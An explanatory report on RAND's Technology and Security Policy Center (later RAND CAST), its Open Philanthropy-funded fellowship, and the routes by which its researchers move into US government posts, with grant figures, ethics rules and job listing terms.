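# RAND's technology and security policy fellowships and the movement of staff into US government

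## RAND, its AI center and the routes into US government

The RAND Corporation, which now calls itself RAND, is a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California. Most of its money comes from the US government. In 2023 it used philanthropic gifts to start a fellowship and a research center on the security risks of artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Some people who worked there later took posts in the White House, federal departments and Congress, and journalists and members of Congress have since asked whether they brought the donors' policy ideas into government.

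The US Army Air Forces started Project RAND (short for "research and development") in 1946, and it became an independent nonprofit two years later. RAND thinks it is best known for its early contributions to computing and its theories of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. It also studies health, education and infrastructure, and runs a graduate school of public policy. It says it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes."

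### Contracts, gifts and access

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, RAND received $426.2 million from contracts and grants and $96.7 million in contributions, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's US contract and grant revenue. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a trade ranking of federal contractors, ranked RAND 99th with $262.9 million, about two thirds of it from defense. Contributions nearly tripled from $32.7 million the year before, and their share of RAND's total revenue rose from about 6% to about 17%.

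RAND's two kinds of funding pay for different things. Under a contract, a client brings a question, and RAND agrees to produce a finished study in set stages and by a set date. For example, the Army asked how best to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines, and RAND's researchers advised it to start slowly and with simple tasks (RAND, 2025). RAND records contract revenue as it incurs costs, and federal clients also cover overhead at rates RAND negotiates with the Defense Contract Management Agency.

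Donors, unlike clients, do not order a particular study. They may restrict a gift to a purpose or a period, as they did with $71.9 million of the 2025 contributions, or leave the choice to RAND. Discretionary gifts have the fewest restrictions, and RAND's president decides how to spend them. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records one that he allocated to the AI center. RAND uses donations for subjects that it considers too new or too urgent to attract a paying client. This gives its managers more say over the research agenda, but donors also influence it by choosing which parts of RAND to support.

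RAND's accounts make it hard for outsiders to tell how much of its money comes from philanthropy. Foundation grants can appear under "contracts and grants" rather than "contributions", so the $96.7 million is not a full count of private money. A single donor, whom RAND does not name in the accounts, owed about 68% of the $51.3 million in promised gifts that RAND had yet to receive in September 2025, and nothing in the accounts links that promise to AI.

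Unlike most other think tanks, RAND can offer donors its standing inside the government. It operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies with long-term sponsorship from a federal agency. One is for the Department of Homeland Security and three are for the Pentagon, including Project AIR FORCE, which dates back to 1946. Federal acquisition rules give such centers more access to government data, staff and facilities than an ordinary contractor. In return, the centers must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs to the sponsor. RAND also does classified research, although it publishes most of its work.

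The special access that acquisition rules grant to RAND's four sponsored centers can help their researchers move into government. A researcher who already briefs officials knows who is hiring and what the office needs, and one who already holds a security clearance can often start sooner. RAND's AI center is not one of the four and sits in a different division, so its staff share RAND's name and network but do not automatically get this access.

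RAND's *How We're Funded* lists the funders whose active projects in fiscal 2025 totaled at least $100,000. They include the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The only Commerce Department bureau listed is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The list does not include the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the department's AI testing center. Large contracts therefore do not explain whatever ties RAND had that year with the Commerce offices most concerned with AI.

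The movement of people between RAND and government did not begin with AI. Donald Rice led RAND before he became Secretary of the Air Force, and RAND's *Leadership* page lists him as a trustee emeritus. The current trustees include former defense secretary Chuck Hagel, former homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano and Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. Any account of the newer fellowship has to consider how often people already moved between RAND and government.

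### Jason Matheny's path to RAND

Jason Matheny, who has led RAND through its expansion into AI, came from government. He holds a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, both from Johns Hopkins University. Early in his career he worked on catastrophic risks, and in 2007 he published an academic article on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later became director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services. The OECD's *Jason Matheny* profile also lists Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity among his earlier employers. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

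After IARPA, Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. He left for the Biden White House in March 2021. MeriTalk reported that he was simultaneously a deputy assistant to the president, the coordinator for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), and the deputy director in charge of security matters at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). RAND (2022) announced him as its sixth president in June 2022. He succeeded Michael Rich, who had led the organization since 2011, on July 5, 2022, and still held the post in 2026.

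Before joining RAND, Matheny had managed research money for the intelligence agencies, built a policy center with philanthropic funds and worked on technology policy in the White House. His knowledge of how officials hire and what they read is useful to a program run in the hope that its people will serve in government. His contacts also make it harder to tell whether the fellowships lead to government jobs, because he could have helped colleagues get those jobs without any fellowship.

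### From TASP and the Meselson Center to RAND CAST

RAND started the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) in 2023. Its founding director, Jeff Alstott, had worked in the same two White House bodies as Matheny. According to the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) biography *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), he had been a director at the NSC and an assistant director at OSTP, and before that he worked in the intelligence community. TASP studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses, especially AI and biotechnology, change international competition and the threats states face. It also ran the fellowship, which pays people to research technology and security for a limited time.

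The Meselson Center worked alongside TASP to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. It is named after Matthew Meselson, the Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Its exact founding date is less clear than TASP's, but RAND calls the pair the "inaugural centers" of its Global and Emerging Risks division, which places its founding at or near the division's start. edX's *Sella Nevo*, an instructor page on the online-course platform, identifies the center's director as Sella Nevo, who had earlier led a flood-forecasting group at Google.

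On October 1, 2025, the two centers merged into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), which now runs the fellowship. RAND's announcement described the merger as combining policy analysis with technical expertise. RAND's *Staff* page lists Nevo as the combined center's founding director. The center remains in the Global and Emerging Risks division, which Matan Chorev has headed since March 2026. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) also lists a separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI in the division. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

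CAST currently researches AI software that can do the center's own analysis, AI and energy, the overlap of AI and biology, AI security, resilience to biological disasters, computing power, "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and technology policy and governance. Its policy and governance researchers develop and criticize specific legal and policy options. RAND says that CAST initiates much of its research itself, with donor support. That leaves a fairly small difference between designing a policy option and advocating it. A researcher can follow RAND's rule against advocacy and still produce a proposal that an official, or the same researcher in a new job, later puts into a draft.

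### Effective altruism, the AI safety community and Open Philanthropy

The effective altruism movement took shape in Oxford around 2010. Its members use evidence and explicit reasoning to try to work out where money or labor does the most good. Many give to global health or animal welfare. Others think the world spends far too little on preventing catastrophes that could kill billions of people, and usually rank engineered pandemics and advanced AI among the top risks. Critics say that estimates of these risks rest on guesswork about unlikely events, and that focusing on them can draw attention away from harms AI already causes.

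The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes and funders concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to the effective altruism movement, but some computer scientists and company employees in the field have none or dislike the label. A job at an AI safety institute is therefore evidence of an interest in AI safety, but only weak evidence of a person's wider philosophy.

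Open Philanthropy is the foundation that connects both groups to RAND. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has paid for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's causes include AI risk, global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and RAND now thanks it and Good Ventures on the page about RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. RAND also thanks Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety research, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which has no particular connection with that community.

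### How a researcher enters government

RAND tells applicants in *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for TASP, that alumni have "gone on to important roles" at the NSC and the Commerce Department, among other institutions. That phrase can cover people who resign from RAND and draw a federal salary, but it could also cover people whom RAND continues to pay while they work in government.

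| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service hire | The agency | A manager in the agency | Permanent or for a fixed term |
| Political appointment | The agency or White House office | A senior official, and ultimately the president | At the pleasure of the appointing official |
| IPA assignment | Usually the home institution, often with reimbursement from the agency | The host agency | Up to two years, with an extension of up to two more |
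| Part-time expert post | The agency, by the day, or nobody; an outside salary can continue | The agency | Usually no more than 130 days in a year |
| Congressional staff job | The House or Senate, from official funds | A member, committee chair or staff director | At will |
| Sponsored congressional fellowship | An outside sponsor | The host office | Usually about a year |

An agency normally advertises a civil service job, its personnel office checks which applicants qualify, and a manager chooses among them. Special hiring authorities let agencies shorten this process when they need scarce technical skills. The person chosen then goes through background checks and, for a national security post, must also get a clearance.

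The new employee then comes under the executive branch's conflict-of-interest rules. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of an organization that currently employs them. Section 209 bars anyone but the government from paying them for their government work. An impartiality rule normally keeps them out of matters in which their former employer is a party for a year, unless an ethics official clears them.

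An official can comply with all of these rules and still bring a think tank's policy proposal into a federal text. The impartiality rule would apply if a former RAND researcher helped to decide on a contract for RAND within that first year. It would generally not apply if the researcher worked on a reporting requirement for companies that train large AI models, even one the researcher had proposed at RAND, because RAND is not a party to the requirement and would rarely gain or lose money from it. The rules also do not automatically cover the interests of a former employer's donors.

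Political appointees get their jobs through the White House personnel office or a department's leadership, and the highest posts need Senate confirmation. Appointees face the same conflict rules as career staff, and presidents sometimes add to them. President Biden's appointees signed a pledge to stay out of matters directly involving a former employer for two years instead of the usual one. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required the pledge.

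An IPA assignment is named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and certain other nonprofits. The agency, the home institution and the individual first sign a written agreement on duties, length and the division of costs. The usual arrangement is a detail, in which the person keeps the home institution's salary and benefits and the agency reimburses the institution for all, some or none of the salary. The agency can instead give the person a temporary federal appointment and pay the salary directly. The person normally returns to the home institution when the assignment ends.

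The law treats borrowed employees as federal employees for most ethics purposes but lets their home institution keep paying their salary. Because that institution is still their employer, Section 208 applies throughout the assignment to any particular matter in which it has a financial stake. Borrowed staff must also have held a permanent position at their home institution for at least 90 days. This could rule out someone on a short fellowship stipend, so whether a person is a RAND fellow or a salaried employee may affect their eligibility.

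Agencies can also take on part-time experts for advice or specialized work, and these experts may keep outside jobs. Most count as "special government employees", and Section 209 does not bar them from drawing an outside salary. Section 208 still covers them, so a RAND employee serving as one would have to stay out of funding decisions that affected RAND. SCAI describes Alstott as an expert at the National Science Foundation, where he ran a technology forecasting program while holding his RAND position. The word "expert" alone does not show which hiring authority the foundation used.

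In Congress, by contrast, each member's office or committee hires its own staff, often quickly and through personal contacts, and can dismiss them just as quickly. Sections 208 and 209 do not apply to these employees, who are instead subject to House or Senate ethics rules. The better-paid among them file public financial disclosures.

Sponsored fellows reach the same offices by a different route. An outside organization selects each fellow and provides a stipend, and the fellow interviews with several offices and joins one that agrees to take them. Scientific societies have run such programs since the 1970s, placing scientists in offices that could not afford to hire one. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, beyond broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In the Senate, a fellow who serves full-time for more than 90 days must agree to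 follow the chamber's code of conduct, and the office must report the arrangement to the ethics committee. How well the House restriction works depends on what counts as a benefit. Work on a bill that gives the sponsor money plainly would, but work on a bill that reflects the sponsor's view of AI risk is much harder to classify.

### Government bodies that test AI

Since 2023, people with a background in AI safety have been able to work not only at older agencies but also at AI evaluation bodies, which are government teams that test advanced models, sometimes before their release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Their staff try to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. They also develop testing methods for others to use. These bodies are not regulators and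 cannot stop a release themselves, so their influence comes from their findings and their choice of which risks to measure.

The British government formed a task force on advanced AI in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which RAND lists among its larger clients. Its employees work under British civil service rules, not the American ones described above.

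The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began the same month, shortly after President Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it in NIST, which has long written voluntary technical standards. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and continued its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but its new mandate put more weight on American competitiveness and on assessing foreign AI systems.

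## Grant records: who paid and how much

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six grants to RAND under its program on AI risk, totaling $32.0 million. It made another grant of $14 million under its biosecurity program. It let Jason Matheny decide how to spend all seven grants, and for most of them it published a sentence or two on how he had divided the money.

| Award date | Amount | Uses listed by Open Philanthropy | Recommended by |
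|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A new technology policy training program and a new research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| May 2023 | $14 million (Politico reported $10 million) | Biosecurity research and a "talent pipeline" for biosecurity | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training program, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies | Luke Muehlhauser |
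| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training program and the research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Not named in the grants list |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |

Muehlhauser led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team, and Snyder-Beattie led its biosecurity work. Most of these gifts have two web pages, one from Open Philanthropy, which recommended the gift, and one from Good Ventures, which usually paid it. Adding up both sets would count the same money twice.

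Open Philanthropy's July 2024 gift to RAND was almost certainly $5 million. Open Philanthropy mentions "July 2024 support" when it describes the next two gifts but gives no figure there. However, its page for the October 2023 gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, links to a $5 million gift from 2024 that is neither the April nor the August one. Good Ventures also reported a $5 million payment to RAND that year. The gift has the same title as those of October 2023 and May 2025, so it probably went to similar uses.

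### Discretionary gifts and commissioned research

Good Ventures had paid RAND for research before, on very different terms. In 2014 Vermont's legislature ordered a study of marijuana legalization, due in January 2015, but set aside no money for it. Beau Kilmer, a drug policy researcher at RAND, thought a useful report would cost at least $123,000. The state found $20,000, and Good Ventures gave the remaining $103,000.

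Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the foundation's reasoning at length, including its doubts. The foundation found RAND's rates "fairly high" and noted that Vermont would get some kind of report anyway, probably from cheaper researchers. After RAND finished, the foundation's staff interviewed Kilmer and looked at the press coverage. The grant worked much like a contract, because the foundation knew what it was buying, from whom and by when.

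Some foundations also attach conditions to their grants, and RAND loses its right to the money if it doesn't meet them. In September 2025 RAND had $20.4 million in conditional promises from foundations and other nongovernmental sources that it could not yet count as revenue. Most of that money was for specific research.

Open Philanthropy did not describe any report, deadline or hurdle for the gifts of 2023 to 2025. Its stated reason for the first gift was confidence in Matheny himself. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites his work at IARPA, at the Georgetown center and in the White House, and gives the Open Philanthropy team's view that RAND was "well-positioned" to use the money. Open Philanthropy repeated this explanation almost word for word for the April 2024 gift.

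Even so, the foundation knew where the money was going by the time it published each page, and the list of uses hardly changed between October 2023 and May 2025. The phrase "at the discretion of" is consistent with Matheny drawing up that list alone or agreeing on it with Muehlhauser beforehand.

Open Philanthropy awarded RAND four gifts totaling $24.0 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. RAND recorded $3.8 million in contributions without donor restrictions that year and $28.9 million with them, so it cannot have booked most of the $24.0 million as unrestricted contributions. RAND may have treated the gifts as restricted to a purpose or a period, or recorded some of them as grants. A gift that Open Philanthropy calls discretionary may still have come with limits that its short public description leaves out.

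### The training program and what it could cost

Four of the gifts, totaling $21.0 million, were at least partly for a "technology policy training program". They were made in April 2023, October 2023, April 2024 and May 2025. The program is almost certainly the fellowship, since the April 2023 gift paid to launch it in the year TASP began. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the program first among four uses but doesn't give the amount for each.

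The $21.0 million is a poor estimate of what RAND spent on fellows. Some of it went to the graduate school, the China center and the research fund. But Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to TASP without mentioning training, and because TASP ran the fellowship, part of that gift could have paid for fellows. The biosecurity gift also covered work to bring people into biosecurity.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. A fellow-year is one person funded for one year. If RAND had spent the whole April 2023 gift on stipends of $200,000, it could have paid for about 27 fellow-years, and at $40,000 about 137. Both figures leave out insurance and overhead, and both assume that the research fund received nothing. A more general formula is:

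$$\text{fellow-years} = \frac{\text{gift} \times \text{share spent on fellows}}{\text{stipend} \times (1 + \text{added cost rate})}$$

If half of the $5.5 million went to fellows, the average stipend was $100,000, and insurance and overhead added 50% to that, the gift would pay for about 18 fellow-years. With the same stipend, no added costs and nothing for the research fund, it would pay for 55. The 50% figures are assumptions, used only to show how much the estimate depends on facts that neither RAND nor the foundation has put on the grant pages. Dividing all $21.0 million by the stipend alone gives 105 to 525 fellow-years, depending on the stipend. This is the maximum for those four gifts, because it assumes RAND spent nothing on their other stated purposes.

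### Why the totals for 2023 differ

Press reports give different totals for 2023, mostly because reporters counted different gifts. In October 2023 Politico reported gifts of $5.5 million in April and $10 million for biosecurity in May, in a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*. These add up to $15.5 million, which explains the "over $15 million" in later articles such as *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*.

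Those articles left out the $10.5 million gift of October 2023. Adding it brings the year's total to $26.0 million, close to the $25 million figure that has also circulated. Tax filings support the $26.0 million total. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from grantmakers' IRS returns, lists 2023 payments from Good Ventures of $5.5 million, $10 million and $10.5 million. It labels all three "general support", consistent with the foundation's description of them as discretionary.

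The figures for the biosecurity gift are harder to reconcile. The $10 million Politico reported matches a payment in the tax filings, so it was probably not an error. But by May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed the amount as $14 million, which would raise the 2023 total to $30.0 million. The foundation may have added $4 million after Politico's article appeared, or promised $14 million at the start and paid it in stages. Good Ventures paid RAND $2 million in 2024 that matches no award in the table and could be part of the difference.

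Grantable also shows payments of $666,667 from Good Ventures in both 2023 and 2024 that match no gift in the table. Open Philanthropy awarded $6 million for TASP in August 2024, but Grantable shows no single payment of that size that year. The money may have come in installments or through another channel. RAND credits some of the foundation's support to the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that holds money for donors and passes it on at their recommendation. Money sent through the trust would not appear as a payment from Good Ventures to RAND.

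Politico also described the April 2023 gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of the Open Philanthropy program that made the gift. The stated uses were the training program and the research fund, so a reader of that passage would not have learned that the money was launching a fellowship.

### The gifts beside RAND's other income

These sums are modest for RAND as a whole. The $24.0 million awarded in fiscal 2024 equaled about 5% of that year's total revenue of $510.7 million, which included investment gains. The only fiscal 2025 gift in the table, $2.5 million in May 2025, equaled about 0.5% of the $469.7 million in revenue on RAND's funding page, a figure that excludes subcontracts and research that RAND starts itself. Averaged over the period, the six AI-program gifts come to roughly $15 million a year, or about 3% of revenue at that level.

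The gifts look much larger when compared with philanthropy alone. The fiscal 2024 awards equal 73% of the $32.7 million in contributions RAND recorded that year, though RAND may have entered some of them elsewhere in its accounts. They also came during a long fundraising campaign, which had raised more than $466 million by November 2024, according to RAND (2024). During the campaign, RAND set up its Global and Emerging Risks division and 18 centers, institutes and endowed chairs. Open Philanthropy's gifts through November 2024, including the one for biosecurity, would make up about 9% of the campaign total if RAND counted them all.

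Grantable attributes $39.3 million of the $50.0 million in grants it found for 2020 to 2024, or 79%, to Good Ventures. That percentage overstates RAND's dependence on one donor because the database misses much of RAND's grant funding. RAND received $32.2 million from foundations in fiscal 2025 alone.

The most useful comparison would be with the budget of TASP or RAND CAST, but RAND's accounts divide its spending into research, management and fundraising, not by center. A sum that is small for RAND as a whole could still have paid for most of a new center. The $6 million for TASP alone would cover 40 people for a year at a full cost of $150,000 each.

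### Other donors to the center

Apart from Open Philanthropy, the largest identifiable source of money for the center's work is the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized by TED. It backs Canary, which RAND CAST runs with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. The remaining $21 million or so, presumably for RAND, is more than any single gift in the table.

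METR names the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, Emerson Collective and the Skoll Foundation among the group's members. Most of their giving has little to do with AI safety, so the center's support extends beyond the donors usually associated with that community. METR does not say which members paid for Canary, but the High Tide Foundation reported in tax filings that it gave RAND $333,334 for the project in 2024.

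Canary pays for testing AI models and for biosecurity research, and neither partner describes it as a source of fellowships. RAND's *Canary* says that RAND's discretionary research funds also support related work. Open Philanthropy's gifts were also at Matheny's discretion, so some of that money could have gone to that work too.

RAND publishes a list of donors who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025, but it covers the whole organization. The seven donors under "Unrestricted Gifts" include Longview, the Stone Effective Giving Fund and the National Philanthropic Trust, "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". The list uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, because RAND updated the list in October 2026, but the support dates from fiscal 2025, before the name change. RAND does not give the amount. Contributions without donor restrictions rose from $3.8 million to $24.7 million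 in fiscal 2025, so at least one of these donors may have given much more than the May 2025 gift.

Jaan Tallinn and Effektiv Spenden, a German organization that advises people on effective giving, appear under "Directed Gifts". RAND thanks Tallinn on its page for the Global and Emerging Risks division, so his money is probably linked to the center's work. The connection is weaker for other donors. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, reported a $1 million grant to RAND in 2024 to "fund charitable activities", which could cover any of RAND's research.

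### Spending on fellows and donor direction

Nobody outside RAND can work out from these records what share of the money reached fellows. The foundation reported what it gave, and RAND reported what it received and spent across the whole organization. A budget for the training program, or a count of fellows with their stipends, would answer the question. RAND's tax return for fiscal 2025, published in July 2026 (RAND, 2026), does not solve the problem of tracing donors, because US law lets public charities withhold contributors' names from the copy they release.

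The records are also weak evidence on the charge that donors gained influence over RAND's research. Open Philanthropy did not publicly ask for any particular finding, and Matheny was formally free to spend the money on work the foundation disliked. But the foundation made five gifts between April 2023 and August 2024, not counting the biosecurity gift.

A president who hopes for another gift has a reason to keep the donor satisfied, even if nobody tells him what to study. The gift agreements and the correspondence between Matheny and Muehlhauser would be much better evidence of whether the foundation shaped the research.

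## Program documents: the fellowship's rules and hiring from the AI safety community

RAND has published the terms it offered its fellows, but not a budget for them. Its fellowship pages and job advertisements from 2023 to 2026 describe work that would suit someone heading for a government job, although RAND did not promise anyone such a job. News of the openings spread through the AI safety community's websites and personal contacts, and also reached chemists and security-cleared workers with no obvious tie to that community.

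### How the fellowship's terms changed

RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, the program's 2023 web page, described a year of paid research that could be extended by up to two years. Anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals could apply, except current RAND staff. RAND accepted applications year-round and announced decisions at least quarterly, so there were no yearly classes of fellows for outsiders to count. The page's illustration is dated March 23, 2023, which suggests that RAND was preparing the program before Open Philanthropy's April gift to launch it.

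The later terms come from RAND's page for applicants and from the board of jobs and courses on the main effective altruism website. The board's *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* dates from when the fellowship was still called TASP, and *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* is the 2026 version. Both listings carry a notice that AI wrote the text, so a detail missing from them is weak evidence that RAND dropped it.

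| Term | 2023 | Later listing, still under the TASP name | 2026, under the CAST name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appointment | Typically one year | Typically six months | Typically six months |
| Maximum stay | Three years | Three years | Three years |
| US stipend | $40,000 to $200,000 | $40,000 to $200,000 | $40,000 to $200,000 |
| Subjects | AI threat assessment; governance of general-purpose AI and of AI for synthetic biology | The center's research areas | AI security, technology policy and governance, or biosecurity |
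| Security clearance | Must be eligible for one | Must be eligible for one | Must be eligible for one |
| Research for RAND's clients | Up to one day a week on average | Up to one day a week | Not mentioned |
| Place of work | US or UK, remote or in an office | US or UK, remote or in an office | US or UK, with San Francisco or Washington preferred |

RAND probably shortened the first appointment from one year to six months before the October 2025 merger, because the six-month term appears in a listing under the old name. An older copy of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* on the same board still has the one-year term.

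RAND also changed its description of the work, from "in-depth, independent research" in 2023 to research within the center's own areas by 2026. Since December 2025 it has considered applicants for only three of those areas. They do not include computing power or energy, which are also on the center's list. Computing power is the subject closest to export controls, so excluding it could reduce the number of future fellows with skills that BIS needs. RAND gave no reason for the limit. It may have had vacancies only in those three areas, and the other teams may still have existing fellows.

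RAND may since have made the fellowship less prominent. In October 2026, the summary of ways to join on the center's main page mentioned staff and students but not fellows. However, RAND's *Site Map* still listed the fellowship in August 2026, so the summary is poor evidence that RAND was closing it.

### How the terms prepare a fellow for government

In 2023 RAND said that the fellowship "develops new generations of policy analysts and implementors," and it still used those words in 2026. Analysts compare policy options for others to choose among, while implementors carry out the chosen policy, for example by writing an agency's rules or running its programs. Think tanks do little of that second kind of work, so the phrase implies that RAND expected some fellows to move to institutions that do. Government is the most obvious of these, though companies and international bodies also carry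 out policy. RAND did not promise to find jobs for fellows.

The time limit makes fellows more likely to move on. A fellow has to find another position within three years, and one who starts on a six-month appointment has to start looking almost at once. A short appointment is also easy to leave when an agency makes an offer. But fellows who finish do not have to leave RAND. RAND kept Kevin Wei as an adjunct analyst after his fellowship, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Gaurav Sett, another former fellow, became a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, according to his RAND biography. Students there work on RAND projects as part of their training.

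A fellowship probably does not count as the permanent position that an IPA assignment requires, so a fellow who wanted to work full-time in an agency would usually have to get a federal job and give up the stipend.

The wide stipend range lets RAND recruit people at very different career stages. *Ashley Lin*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes a fellow who was still completing degrees at Georgetown. The fellowship can give someone at that stage their first publications and references. A mid-career engineer paid at the upper end of the range could spend a year learning about policy without losing much income. RAND also gives US fellows health insurance or helps them pay for it, which matters because most working-age Americans get coverage through a job.

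Fellows must be eligible for a security clearance, but RAND does not say it will get them one. A US clearance generally requires citizenship, and people cannot apply for one without sponsorship from an agency or an approved contractor. British applicants to the fellowship need either citizenship or at least a year's residence. The clearance requirement screens out people who could not take most national security jobs.

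In 2025 RAND was less strict with its salaried researchers, preferring but not requiring that they be eligible for a clearance. If the fellowship rule existed only to let people work on RAND's classified projects, RAND would have had at least as much reason to apply it to salaried staff. This difference makes it more likely that RAND had fellows' later careers in mind. Immigration law could also explain the difference, because an employer can sponsor a visa more easily for an employee than for someone on a stipend.

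Fellows can spend one day a week on client-sponsored research, which gives them their most direct contact with government inside the program. RAND's clients are mostly federal agencies, and a fellow on one of their projects can learn what officials ask for, how they comment on drafts and which findings they can use. The work is optional and takes up at most about 26 working days in a six-month fellowship. RAND gives its Stanton nuclear security fellows the same allowance, and it probably copied the AI program's clause from its older fellowships.

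Soon after RAND chose its subjects in 2023, governments began hiring for them. The British and American AI safety institutes, both founded that November, wanted people who could judge whether an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. A fellow who had worked on threat assessment or on AI for synthetic biology (redesigning organisms for new purposes) would have had relevant work to show them. RAND had probably chosen these subjects before it could have known about either institute.

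### Salaried residents and associates

RAND also hired salaried researchers for fixed terms, and their work was closer to that of a government policy adviser. In July 2025 RAND advertised for AI policy research residents at TASP. It offered one-year appointments, renewable for up to three years in total, in order to "create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change." Residents could then seek longer-term employment at RAND. Pay ran from $115,400 to $246,600 across three overlapping grades:

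- Associate: $115,400 to $167,300
- Specialist: $137,000 to $209,000
- Expert: $157,800 to $246,600

An applicant for the lowest grade needed a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience or a bachelor's degree with five.

Residents did "rapid-response work for decisionmakers" as well as longer studies for publication. In rapid-response work, a researcher answers an official's question by setting out the options, with the case for and against each, in time for the decision. RAND wanted residents to develop policy options whenever "policy windows" arose, the short periods when officials are ready to act. One example it gave was its reply to the White House's 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan. Anyone could send comments, so this example does not show privileged access.

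RAND preferred applicants who had worked in the US government or advised it on technology and security, but did not require this experience. It named the White House, Congress and several departments, and especially valued experience of the interagency process, in which departments negotiate a common position before a decision reaches senior officials. So RAND was looking for people who had already been in government while also training people who might go there.

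Residents could choose, to some extent, among topics that included US administrative law, AI safety standards, Chinese AI, energy supply and plans for a loss of control over AI systems. Loss of control is a central worry of the AI safety community. The other topics would be familiar to many researchers outside it.

RAND's *AI Policy Research Associate*, from May 2025, offered a more junior version of the job, paying $47,100 to $156,500 and requiring only a bachelor's degree. RAND asked applicants to describe their career goals and a research idea, including what "important policy decisions it might inform." RAND could use the answers to select for an interest in changing policy before it interviewed anyone.

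RAND kept hiring residents after the merger. Its January 2026 job listing, *AI Policy Research Resident*, gave a pay range of $88,000 to $211,900. *AI Policy Resident*, from that May, gave $110,900 to $183,300 and covered only the associate and specialist grades. The May figures for those two grades were lower than the July 2025 figures, but RAND had changed the job titles in between, so it may not have cut anyone's pay.

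The center also advertised for a more senior research lead, whose job would largely be to manage its engagement with the White House, regulators, the intelligence community and foreign governments. RAND offered $146,200 to $261,400 for the post. The lead would use their "policy network" to spot opportunities and steer the center's research toward what policymakers needed. RAND was therefore paying for existing government contacts as well as research skill. Someone in this post could take a proposal to officials without taking a government job.

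### Where the openings appeared

The effective altruism opportunities board listed the fellowship from its TASP years into 2026. It also listed salaried jobs at the center, such as *AI Evaluations Research Associate*, a one-year post with a July 2025 deadline on a team that tested AI capabilities. The board sorts entries by how they might help a reader do good. It put the TASP fellowship under "building career capital," the movement's term for gaining skills, credentials and contacts that make someone more influential later, and in 2026 it added "direct high impact."

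Those labels show that the people who run the board at first saw the fellowship as a step toward something else. They aren't evidence of what RAND wanted, and the AI-written summaries suggest that the board's staff took the details from RAND's website themselves, perhaps without RAND asking.

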